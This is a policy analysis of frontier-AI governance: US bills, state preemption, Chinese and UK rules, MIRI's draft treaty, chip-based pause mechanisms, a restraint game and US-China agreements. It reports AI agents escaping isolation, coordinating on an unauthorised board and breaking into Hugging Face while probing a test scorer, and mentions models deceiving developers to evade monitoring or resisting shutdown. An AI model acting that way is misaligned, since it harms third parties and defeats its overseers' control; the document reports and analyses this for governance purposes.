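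The bill counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards its threshold of 10^26 operations, which settles one of the earlier disputes over measurement. Officials could raise the threshold, but only Congress could lower it to account for more efficient algorithms.

Critical safety incidents include stolen weights, loss of control, and a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The developer would have 72 hours to report an incident to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. If an incident threatened imminent death or serious injury, the developer would have to inform law enforcement within 24 hours. Deciding what counts as an incident could take a long time. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, the definition of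 a reportable incident was still not settled.

The annual auditor would check whether a large developer had followed its framework, while licensed verifiers would assess whether the framework was good enough. The verifiers would have access to unredacted records, staff and systems, and would report to the developer and the government at least every six months. The developer would have two weeks to explain how it would fix any problems, and the verifier would then have another week to assess the response.

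They would judge a model by whether its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This standard could allow a large risk if a developer expected a large enough benefit, and people who agree about the danger may disagree about the benefit.

Verification would also start late. Officials would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and very large developers would have a year after the first suitable verifier got its licence. Even if that licence came the same day as the rules, assessments might not begin until about 18 months after the bill became law. If the largest training run grew fivefold a year, it would be about 11 times larger by then.

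The emergency power has no such delay. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk":

1. On a preliminary judgement, the Secretary issues a provisional order lasting up to 45 days. The developer first gets a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent.
2. The developer has ten days to request a hearing, at which the Secretary must show adequate evidence. A decision follows within 30 days of the request.
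3. The Secretary can then issue a final order for 90 days, with written reasons, and renew it on a fresh finding.
4. The developer can challenge the final order in federal court. Until then, courts can hear only constitutional objections.

Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and wilful violators could go to prison for up to ten years. Orders would normally extend to later models trained substantially on the banned model's outputs, so a developer couldn't evade an order through distillation.

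This would give officials an express power to halt a training run, which neither Biden's order nor any of the state laws did. The Secretary could use it only after learning of the run, and the bill doesn't require anyone to announce one. Warnings would come from incident reports, the quarterly summaries and the verifiers, who must refer an imminent danger within 72 hours.

The emergency power is also poorly suited to enforcing an international limit on training. Each order covers one developer's models and lapses unless the Secretary makes a new finding every 90 days. The bill would make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. A standing limit on every training run above a certain size would need another legal basis, probably another law.

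The July bill would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers covering disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits or incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. The June draft had a broader ban on state rules but limited it to three years, while the July bill has no time limit. Fiefia thinks even a three-year ban would be too long, saying "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

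On 19 November Trahan released an outline that reverses much of this. The federal law would override weaker state laws but not those that protect people more, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). She had not published the full text by the end of the month. The change would let Illinois keep stronger audits, but companies fear it would leave them with different rules in each state. Someone would also have to decide which law is "more protective" when one has a shorter deadline and the other a broader definition.

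### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill on 3 September, numbered S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had set up rules and a way of reviewing models. MeriTalk describes the regulator as a new cabinet-level agency.

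The pause would apparently apply to training runs of at least 10^25 operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. At the useful speed assumed in earlier examples, 2,900 H100s could finish a run of that size in 100 days, so the pause would affect many companies besides the leading developers.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence partly as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, and also includes systems that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists further criteria, such as being able to speed up AI research, break into secured systems or keep running when someone tries to shut the system down. Developers already use frontier models to write their internal code, and some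 models have carried out unauthorised cyberattacks. The ban might therefore cover models that exist now, depending on how the criteria combine, and a court would have to decide what "broad" means.

Violators would face criminal penalties. Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI 'Superintelligence'* compares them with those for illegally developing nuclear weapons.

The bill would also direct the government to seek international agreements that prevent superintelligence anywhere, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. The FRONTIER Act does not. Like *A Narrow Path*, the Sanders and Casar bill would have one country stop first and then persuade the others. American developers would lose ground to foreign ones if the talks dragged on, which makes the bill hard to pass and to keep in force.

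### The midterm elections and the veto

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026 and will take control in January. Crowell & Moring cite an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress. Wiener won a House seat and wants federal safety standards with independent verification.

Bills that have not passed lapse when the old Congress ends, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. The new majority can decide which ones get hearings and votes. The many proposals include a bill by Ted Lieu that would require companies to be able to shut down their systems and a plan by Mark Warner for government testing. The Associated Press found no clear consensus on the core ideas, or on whether federal law should override state laws.

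President Trump can still veto any bill Congress passes. Overriding him takes two thirds of the votes in each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. Most bills also need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate. A bill supported only by Democrats would therefore fail.

A compromise that Trump would sign is more realistic. The FRONTIER Act's lead sponsor is a Republican, and Crowell & Moring counted 11 co-sponsors from both parties by mid-November. Congress could also attach AI rules to a bill the president needs, as it is doing with the chip measures in the defence bill. This can work even against his wishes, since the only veto Congress overrode in his first term was of a defence bill.

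Congressional committees can hold hearings and demand documents without the president's signature. They could force developers to disclose how they handled particular training runs or incidents. Congress would learn only about individual cases this way, and companies would have no duty to keep comparable records.

### China and the United Kingdom

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services have been binding since August 2023. They apply to companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China and exempt development that never reaches the public. Before launching a service that could influence public opinion, a company must complete a security assessment and register its algorithm.

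Regulators can inspect these services and ask about the source, amount and type of training data, how workers labelled it and how the algorithm works. The company must provide technical help. Under guidance issued in 2024, companies also check at least 4,000 items of training data by hand, and at least 96% must be acceptable. Inspectors mainly look for illegal or politically unacceptable content, and they usually have reason to inspect only once a company is planning or running a public service. The Measures set no compute threshold and do not require a company to announce a training run.

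The AI Safety Governance Framework, now in version 3.0, covers a wider set of dangers. Version 2.0, from September 2025, already covered AI that escapes human control or helps people make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. The framework is non-binding, but companies may follow it because officials expect them to.

Chinese officials could probably stop a training run without any AI law, since they have many informal ways to pressure a company. But informal pressure leaves few records that another government could check.

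The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests frontier models under voluntary agreements with developers. The government said in 2024 that it would legislate for the most powerful models, but it had not introduced a bill by autumn 2026.

### What each government could show the others

The table compares the main regimes by the information and powers they would give a government.

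| Regime | Notice before training | Outside evaluation during training | Incident reports | Data centre reporting | Power to stop a run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, in force | Partly: within two weeks of knowing a run will pass 10^25 FLOP | No; the voluntary code includes developers' own tests during development | Yes | Energy use, under a separate law | No, but can keep a model off the market |
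| California, in force; New York, from 2027 | No | No | Yes: 15 days and 72 hours | No | No |
| Executive Order 14409 and the Accord, voluntary | No | No; reviews before release and outside auditors | No | No | No |
| FRONTIER Act, bill | No; large companies register once a year | Partly: verifiers assess very large companies, not each run | Yes: 72 hours | No | Yes, in an emergency |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, bill | Left to the new regulator | Left to the new regulator | Left to the new regulator | Left to the new regulator | Yes, through the general pause |
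| China's generative AI measures, in force | No | No; assessment before public launch | Illegal content; cyber incidents under other rules | No | Services only |
| United Kingdom, voluntary | No | By agreement with developers | No | No | No |

The lack of data centre reporting is the most serious gap, because a government can't vouch for its companies without knowing how many chips they have and where. The American government collects less of the relevant information now than it did in 2024, when Biden's order required reports on both large training runs and large clusters.

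Few governments know about a training run before it ends. Under the notice rule in Article 52, officials in Brussels may learn about some American runs before US officials have a right to know about them. But the Commission must keep companies' secrets, and it hears only from developers that plan to sell in Europe.

None of the laws requires developers to keep the training transcripts and hashes that inspectors would need to replay part of a run. A verifier under the FRONTIER Act could ask for whatever records existed, then give an opinion on whether the benefits outweighed the risks. A Chinese official could not check that opinion, and might weigh the benefits of an American model differently. The official could much more easily test a statement that no run exceeded a certain number of FLOP.

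The rules also omit governments' own activities. The AI Act does not cover military systems, and the FRONTIER Act excludes "lawful activity of the Federal Government" from its definition of catastrophic risk. Even if the United States published complete records for every company, a rival government could still be unsure what the Pentagon was doing.

Some of these gaps would be easy to close. The FRONTIER Act's annual registration already includes a company's owners and offices, and Trahan could add the company's large computing clusters and the training runs it plans for the coming year. The Commerce Department's 2024 reporting proposal covered both.

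## Treaty drafts and the dispute over who should act first, 2025 and 2026

Even if Congress closed those gaps, American rules would not stop a developer in another country, so many people who think superintelligence could kill everyone prefer to seek a treaty first. By late 2025 they had draft treaties with specific numbers. In 2026, an AI-run break-in and a call from the head of Anthropic to slow down made the speed of AI development a mainstream political question, and people began to argue about who should slow down first.

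### MIRI's draft agreement

In November 2025 MIRI published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a complete draft treaty with a commentary on each article. The treaty would halt the development of more capable general-purpose AI, possibly for decades, but people could go on using existing models. Scher and colleagues worry mainly about alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend.

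The United States and China would lead a coalition that other countries could join. At first only these two would sit on its Executive Council, which would decide by consensus, so each would have a veto. A technical body would run the system and could change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it.

The draft sorts training runs by size:

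- Governments would ban runs above 10^24 FLOP.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, developers would have to report a run in advance and open their code and data to inspection. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve it in writing.
- Below 10^22 FLOP, developers could train freely.

A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP covers further training of existing models. Without it, a developer could keep improving one of the 50 to 100 models that had passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025.

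The ban would start at a tenth of the European threshold and a hundredth of the American ones. Training GPT-4 took about 20 times as much compute as this limit, and training DeepSeek-V3 took about three times as much. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody can predict which run will produce a dangerous model, and because better algorithms will make models trained with this much compute more capable by the time a treaty takes effect. The technical body could allow larger runs for uses such as medicine or self-driving cars.

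Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility within 120 days. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely. Scher and colleagues chose 16 partly because a cluster that small would need years to reach the banned level. The table gives their estimates, which assume about 10^15 useful FLOP/s per chip, two and a half times the speed assumed in the earlier examples.

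| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | When authorities might register it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 2 minutes | About 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | About 3 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | Year 2 |

The last row conflicts with the 120-day deadline, because Scher and colleagues expect governments to find the smallest clusters only in the second year. Clusters of 1,000 chips matter more because they could exceed the limit in under two weeks and, according to the commentary, it is unclear how easily governments could find them.

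The top row shows a different danger, that a country openly breaking the treaty could pass the limit within hours, long before anyone could respond. Scher and colleagues considered destroying the world's AI chips, which might force a violator to spend a decade or more rebuilding. They decided that the benefits of existing AI justified keeping the chips and monitoring them. Operators would have to switch off any chips whose use inspectors could not verify.

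Coalition members could buy new AI chips fairly freely, while exporters would normally refuse to sell to anyone else. Chipmaking equipment would face stricter rules even among members, because a country could join, build factories and then leave.

### Limits on research, and enforcement against outsiders

Limits on training would become less effective if research continued. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a capability that needs 10^24 FLOP today would need less than 10^22 after a little over four years, and anyone could then train it without telling the inspectors.

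The draft would ban or control research on more efficient training of general-purpose models, on training across scattered sites and on better AI chips. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, could continue. To check compliance, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that leading AI companies employ around 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential.

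The draft acknowledges that a small group working on a new approach with ordinary computers would be hard to detect. This is probably its weakest part. The draft would also apply something like the secrecy of the 1946 Atomic Energy Act to a field whose methods are already widely known.

The treaty would also apply to countries that never signed it. Members would start with diplomacy, sanctions and visa bans. If those failed and there was credible evidence that someone was working towards superintelligence, members could sabotage the project, seize chips or, as a last resort, bomb the data centre. Other members would agree not to treat a proportionate attack as aggression. Scher and colleagues cite the Stuxnet computer attack on Iran's centrifuges and the air strikes on its nuclear sites in June 2025 as precedents.

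Such threats might deter a small country, but they are less believable between two nuclear powers. If China or the United States cheated, the other would more likely respond by starting to train again.

The draft also lets either of the two founders block a surprise inspection of its own territory, because these "challenge inspections" need the Council's consensus. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, it takes a three-quarters vote to stop one. American and Chinese intelligence agencies would keep watching each other, and inspectors would always be present in the declared data centres, but challenge inspections are meant for hidden sites.

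A country could leave the treaty with a year's notice, but it would first have to hand over or disable its large clusters and chipmaking equipment. It would also remain open to attack if it worked towards superintelligence. Scher and colleagues cite North Korea, which left the NPT and accepted sanctions to get a bomb, as an example of how hard it is to deter withdrawal.

They write that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist, and an appendix describes one possible route to it. The United States and China would begin with a joint declaration and start tracking chips. Later they would confidentially exchange the locations and capacities of their data centres every year and announce large training runs in advance. They would then test the inspection methods, and the ban would follow. Another appendix lists steps the American government could take immediately, including regular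 information-sharing with AI companies.

MIRI accepts national preparation and gradual confidence-building, so its position is closer to the staged approach than its draft treaty suggests. The disagreement is about whether one country should stop its own developers before other countries agree to stop theirs.

### Building a pause into the hardware

A treaty or a national law could also enforce the limit through mechanisms in the chips themselves. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) combine several such mechanisms into a "Compute Pause Button". Most of these researchers are independent, and one belongs to the campaign group PauseAI.

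The most direct mechanism is a cap on the FLOP used in training. A secure processor beside each chip, as in the FlexHEG designs, would count operations and attach a digital receipt to every intermediate result. Each receipt would include the running total, so anyone with the finished weights could trace the computation back to the random numbers training started from. The hardware would stop a run before it passed the limit. Developing this mechanism would take several years of research.

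Offline licensing could be ready within a year. Each chip would be allowed a fixed number of operations, and once it had used them up, it would shut down or slow drastically until its owner obtained a new licence. The owner could load the licence from a disk, so the system would work without an internet connection.

Suppose each licence covers 30 days of full use. The 10^26 FLOP run in the earlier example keeps 29,000 chips busy for 100 days, so its developer would need to renew every chip's licence three times. A regulator could stop the run within 30 days by refusing to renew the licences.

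The drawback is that a budget of operations limits serving customers as well as training. If the regulator refused to renew the licences in a data centre that did both, the chatbots running there would stop too. The quick version would also depend on firmware, which a capable state could probably alter, and someone might forge licences.

Al Ramiah and colleagues also consider restricting the connections between chips, so that nobody could join enough of them for a large training run. But they cite work by Google DeepMind showing that developers can train large models across links a hundred times slower than before. Another mechanism would encrypt a model's weights during training, so that nobody could release the model without a key from an outside body, though the developer could still misuse it internally.

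A developer could also evade a limit by splitting one run into several that each stay below it. Al Ramiah and colleagues therefore propose adding a worldwide chip registry, customer checks at cloud companies, and controls on chip exports and production. They leave the threshold open but suggest lowering it whenever a new model matches the performance of earlier ones with less compute.

Either a national regulator or a treaty body could issue the licences, so the hardware doesn't settle who should act first. The hardware would work best domestically, because a Chinese company would be unlikely to buy chips that an American official could switch off unless a Chinese official had equal control over American ones.

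### How 2026 changed the debate

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, published an independent investigation in August. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's scorer worked.

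The break-in strengthened the case for national rules because it happened during an internal test at an American company. The victim reported it before the developer knew its own agents were involved. A national regulator could demand better containment and faster reporting without waiting for China.

It also exposed a problem with MIRI's draft. In August 2025 Scher and colleagues thought it reasonably safe to let people keep running existing models, because these did not obviously seem able to help much in building superintelligence. They warned that once a dangerous model existed, governments would have to control its use as well as its training, which would be much more intrusive. A treaty signed after July 2026 would have to deal with models that can organise a cyberattack.

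The term "pacing" soon entered the debate. An open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, called for an international effort to slow the arrival of more capable AI. *How to pace the US frontier*, a post by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2040*, defines pacing as moderating when AI above a given capability level is developed in a given jurisdiction. In *AI 2040*, countries coordinate before they introduce serious rules at home, but the post suggests that in reality it may be better to start with domestic rules and extend them abroad.

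On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. It proposes three steps:

1. AI companies let independent evaluators work inside them.
2. The industry coordinates how fast it develops new models.
3. Governments cooperate globally.

This is also a staged plan, but it begins with companies instead of laws. Anthropic committed to taking the first step regardless of what others did. According to the news agency ANI, Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match that commitment, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right".

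The second step is harder for companies to take by themselves. Competition law generally restricts agreements between rivals to limit what they produce, so the companies might need the government's permission. They also have to agree with each other, and on 15 September, according to ETV Bharat, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry did not need to slow down as a whole.

President Trump rejected the idea. Axios reported that by 14 September he had said the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Later that month he promised never to "stifle" AI and said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". The voluntary accord he signed on 29 September did not limit training.

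### A game with two countries

A simple game shows what the two sides disagree about. Two countries, A and B, each choose whether to restrain their AI developers or race. The first number in each cell is A's payoff, the second is B's, and higher is better.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B restrains, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by restraining. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by restraining. Racing is better for A in both cases, and the same is true for B. Both therefore race and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both restrained. The investment blog Continuations describes AI companies as stuck in the same position, since none can slow down alone without losing ground but all would gain if they slowed down together.

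Inspections can change this. Suppose the countries agree to restrain, and A considers cheating. If nobody notices, A gets 4. If B notices, it starts racing again and A gets 1. With p as the chance of detection, cheating pays on average:

4(1 - p) + 1p = 4 - 3p

Honest restraint yields 3, so it is the better choice when 3 > 4 - 3p, or p > 1/3. The inspectors only need to catch more than one in three violations.

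AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspectors working beside a company's staff, with access to its records and hardware, could make it extremely difficult to hide an unapproved training run. This is plausible for known data centres, but a cheating government would probably use an undeclared one. If inspectors caught only 30% of undeclared clusters, as in the earlier example from Baker and colleagues, cheating there would have a payoff of 3.1, slightly more than honesty.

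Good inspections also don't guarantee an agreement, because each country still does better by racing if it is sure the other will race. Let q be the chance that the other country restrains, and suppose that whoever catches the other cheating starts racing too, which gives both countries 1. Restraint then pays 3q + p(1 - q), while racing pays (4 - 3p)q + (1 - q). Restraint is better when:

q > (1 - p) ÷ 2p

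Better inspections reduce the trust an agreement requires. If inspectors catch half of all violations, a government should restrain itself only if it thinks there is more than a 50% chance that the other government will too. If they catch 80%, a chance above 12.5% is enough.

Now suppose that racing alone is worth only 2, perhaps because a government thinks it might lose control of its own AI. If B restrains, A gets 3 by restraining and 2 by racing, so it prefers restraint even without inspectors. If B races, A still prefers to race. The countries no longer have a reason to cheat, but each still needs to believe that the other will restrain.

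With this lower payoff, it makes sense for one country to go first. If A visibly restrains itself, B gets 3 by following and 2 by racing alone, so it follows. With the original numbers, B would get 4 by racing and A would get 0. A could protect itself by making its restraint conditional, as *Keep the Future Human* proposes. B would then expect its payoff to fall to 1 once A noticed B racing, but A would again need a good chance of noticing.

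A higher prize has the opposite effect. If racing alone were worth 10, inspectors would have to catch more than 78% of violations. The argument over who should act first therefore depends heavily on how much governments think they would gain by winning the race.

MIRI calls a race to superintelligence "lose-lose" because it expects the winner to die with everyone else. If governments shared this view, they would need little inspection. An essay in Lawfare says participants in the race believe that the winner will "rule the world" and that coming second could mean annihilation if war broke out. The essay calls the race misguided, but a government that believes the stakes are this high will want very good inspections before it holds back.

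### The best case for each position

On the staged view, national rules should come first because a treaty would depend on them. MIRI's draft treaty would give governments 120 days to list every cluster of more than 16 H100s, but the United States doesn't currently require companies to report even their largest data centres. A country that had already counted its chips and trained its inspectors would be much more likely to meet the deadline.

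A national law also lets a government show that companies can operate under the rules. The government can then bargain with other countries by offering to keep its restrictions if they match them, or threatening to lift them if they don't. The AI Futures Project adds that slowing American companies would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to work from. They would gain less from distilling weaker models, for example.

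Those who want countries to act together or not at all reply that a country that holds back alone could give up its lead for nothing. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the nearest Chinese company would catch up only about six months into an American pause. The world would then face the same danger from a different developer. They don't think an agreement between the United States and China would be enough either, since another country would probably catch up within a couple of years.

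A failed attempt could also make later ones harder. If Chinese models overtook American ones during a pause, voters might blame the pause, and the next president could oppose any limits. A domestic fight could also reduce support for an international plan, as in 1946.

Opponents of any limits share the worry about falling behind. They argue that if China won't stop and inspectors can't verify whether it has, the United States is safer with the better AI. A lead might also let American companies find and fix problems before weaker versions of the same systems spread. Limits, they say, would delay benefits in medicine and science.

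This case is strongest if the country that wins the race can control what it has built. The Hugging Face break-in is evidence against that assumption, since OpenAI did not know what its agents had done until a week after the attack. Supporters of racing could answer that OpenAI found and investigated the problem, and that they would rather an American company learned from it than a Chinese one, but this assumes each failure will be small enough to learn from.

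### How much a country would lose by acting alone

How much a country loses by moving before others depends first on what it does. The reports on training runs and clusters that the Commerce Department proposed in 2024 would have taken the whole industry about as many hours a year as two or three full-time employees work. Such a rule would not noticeably slow companies that spend billions of dollars on chips. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues more broadly that AI safety would affect the race so little that it isn't clear whether it would help or hurt the United States.

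By contrast, if Chinese developers kept up their pace, a three-month American ban on new training runs would cut the average US lead, which Epoch AI estimated at seven months, to about four. At the low end of Epoch AI's range, the lead would fall to one month. A year-long ban would probably put China ahead.

These figures may overstate the loss. Following is easier than leading because the leader has already shown what works, and others can learn from its models. Without a leader to follow, Chinese companies would have to make the next advance themselves with far fewer chips. *America First*, a newsletter essay, starts from the claim that only one country can produce a frontier model and asks whether the United States could therefore slow down without a global agreement. It points out that the supposed need for coordination rests on the idea that China would otherwise overtake the United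 States.

Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, make a national halt less effective. In late September 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, a closed model, led the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combined score from many tests, with 58 points. The best open-weight models were all Chinese. Xiaomi reported 46.3 for its MiMo-V2.6-Pro, ahead of GLM-5.3 at 45 and Kimi K3 at 44. Claude's lead of about 12 points doesn't convert directly into a lead in months.

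That gap gives the United States some room to slow down first, though perhaps only for a few months. It also supports MIRI's view that a halt must cover many countries, since a developer anywhere can download an open-weight model and train it further. MIRI's draft could limit that training but could not recall the weights.

The gap also weakens the argument that racing keeps powerful AI from a rival. After years of fast American development and tightening chip controls, Chinese companies were only months behind and were giving their models away. More racing could keep the United States ahead without extending its lead much.

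Faster progress could change these estimates. Amodei wrote in September that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better ones, was starting across the industry. If it speeds up research, a lead of a few months could matter far more. A country would then lose more by pausing alone, but there would also be less time to negotiate a pause that includes everybody.

### What polls say about pace

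American polls generally show support for caution, but the results depend on how the questions are worded. In a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank focused on technological competition, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Only 9% wanted it to develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. The question combined safety with data security, so people worried mainly about their privacy would also have chosen the first answer.

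The Future of Life Institute, which organised a 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development, asked about superhuman AI in another 2025 survey. A combined 64% thought either that nobody should develop it until it was proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Just 5% supported fast development without regulation.

Both surveys predate the Hugging Face break-in. The November 2026 exit poll is more recent, but it measured how much AI and data centres mattered to voters, not whether they wanted development to slow down.

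These results count against having no limits, but they provide little evidence about who should act first. To find that out, a pollster would have to ask whether the United States should slow down even if China did not, and whether people's answers would change if inspectors could check what China was doing.

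## What governments have agreed with one another, 2023 to November 2026

Governments were already negotiating with one another about AI while experts argued over who should act first. The table sorts the main results into binding, written and oral agreements. Binding agreements create legal duties for the countries that ratify them. Written agreements are published texts without legal force, and oral agreements are known from what a leader or minister said afterwards.

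| Agreement | Participants | Form | Closest it comes to training or chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries, including the US and China, and the EU | Written | Encourages developers to be open about how they control risks |
| Seoul ministerial statement, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Written | Plans shared risk thresholds |
| Council of Europe convention, September 2024 | Countries that ratify it | Binding | Risk assessments, with most research exempt |
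| Nuclear statement in Lima, November 2024 | US and China | Written | Nothing |
| Network of AI safety institutes, November 2024 | Nine countries and the EU at the start | Written | Joint tests of models |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | About 60 countries, without the US or UK | Written | Study of AI's energy use |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue, August 2025 | All UN members | Written | Reports and meetings |
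| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | More than 80 countries, including the US and China | Written | General support for secure AI |
| Dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | US and China | Written, in separate statements | Warnings about incidents |
| Human involvement in military decisions, November 2026 | US and China | Oral | Nothing |
| "Joint guardrails", November 2026 | US and China | Oral | Undefined |

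None of these agreements limits a training run or obliges a government to report its chips.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The summits began at Bletchley Park in England, where the signatories recognised that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They agreed to study the risks together while each country wrote its own policies. Those policies could include regulation, but no country committed to it.

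The promise closest to a limit on training came from companies. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 developers, including China's Zhipu AI, said they would not develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below a level that each company set for itself. Ministers at the same summit planned to work on shared thresholds for severe risks before the next meeting, in Paris. China took part in the ministers' talks but did not sign their statement.

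The Paris statement of February 2025 contained no such thresholds, but the United States and Britain still refused to sign it. A year later in New Delhi, the United States and China both endorsed a declaration that was voluntary and so general that countries with opposing policies could all support it.

### The network of AI safety institutes

Belfield expected an international agency to grow out of cooperation between the government institutes that test advanced models. Ten of these institutes, or the governments behind them, formed a network in San Francisco in November 2024. The founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States.

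Members compared their methods by testing the same models, starting with Meta's Llama 3.1. Such exercises are useful groundwork, because two governments can't agree on a limit for a dangerous capability if their tests give different results. But the network can't make a developer hand over a model, so its members depend on national law or the companies' goodwill for access.

The network's purpose has also narrowed. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. In December the network also dropped "safety" from its name, becoming the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name fits the first part of Belfield's plan, work on common tests, better than the later parts, in which the institutes would set safeguards and monitor companies.

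### The Council of Europe convention

The only binding agreement in the table comes from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 members that is separate from the European Union. Its convention on AI opened for signature in September 2024, and countries outside Europe can also sign. The United States signed on the first day, but a country is bound by the convention only after ratifying it.

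Members must assess and reduce the risks that AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must apply the rules to public authorities. For private companies, they may either apply the same rules or address the risks in another suitable way.

Frontier training mostly falls outside the convention. The convention does not cover national defence, and members may exempt work that protects national security. It also leaves out research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with people's rights. A government could therefore meet all its duties without knowing that a large training run was taking place on its territory. Members report to one another on what they have done, and the convention has no inspectors.

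### The United Nations and China's proposed organisation

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up a panel of 40 experts to assess the evidence on AI, and a yearly meeting of governments called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. According to the United Nations (2026), governments met for the first Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 to discuss cooperation and share good practice. The panel's co-chairs report to the General Assembly up to twice a year. Both bodies deal only with non-military AI, and neither can tell a government what to do. The United States voted against appointing the panel's members.

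The ozone agreements also began with research and cooperation, but the prospect of stricter national rules helped produce binding limits within two years. The UN's work on AI is under no comparable pressure.

In July 2025 Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, probably to be based in Shanghai. Chinese officials presented it as a way to coordinate rules and give poorer countries better access to AI, and the proposal included no limits on compute. Asia Times (2026) reports that China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly from the Global South, at a July 2026 conference in Shanghai.

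This matters for plans that use chips to attract members. O'Keefe worried that China might offer technology on easier terms than an American-led group would. A country that can get Chinese chips good enough for its purposes has less reason to accept inspections in return for American ones.

### The dialogue and the incident channel

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to hold government talks on AI, and officials met in Geneva in May 2024. In Lima that November, the two presidents affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting.

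The talks resumed under President Trump. He and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to hold a dialogue between the two governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, diplomats and science officials had led the first round, but trade negotiators were now coordinating the talks. These negotiators already met often. The analysis therefore predicted that the dialogue would focus more on trade and cover export controls as well as AI models.

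After Xi's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, the United States and China each announced a dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for incidents, but they used different terms. The White House referred to a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, and to "SI incidents". China referred to an "AI dialogue", with the next round in November, and to "AI-related incidents", according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026). The two armed forces also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

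The main difference is what each side calls the technology. The White House said both sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence". China's Foreign Ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, and kept using "artificial intelligence". The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, not just for systems far more capable than humans. If officials write detailed rules for the channel, they will have to decide whether a "super intelligence incident" can involve an ordinary chatbot.

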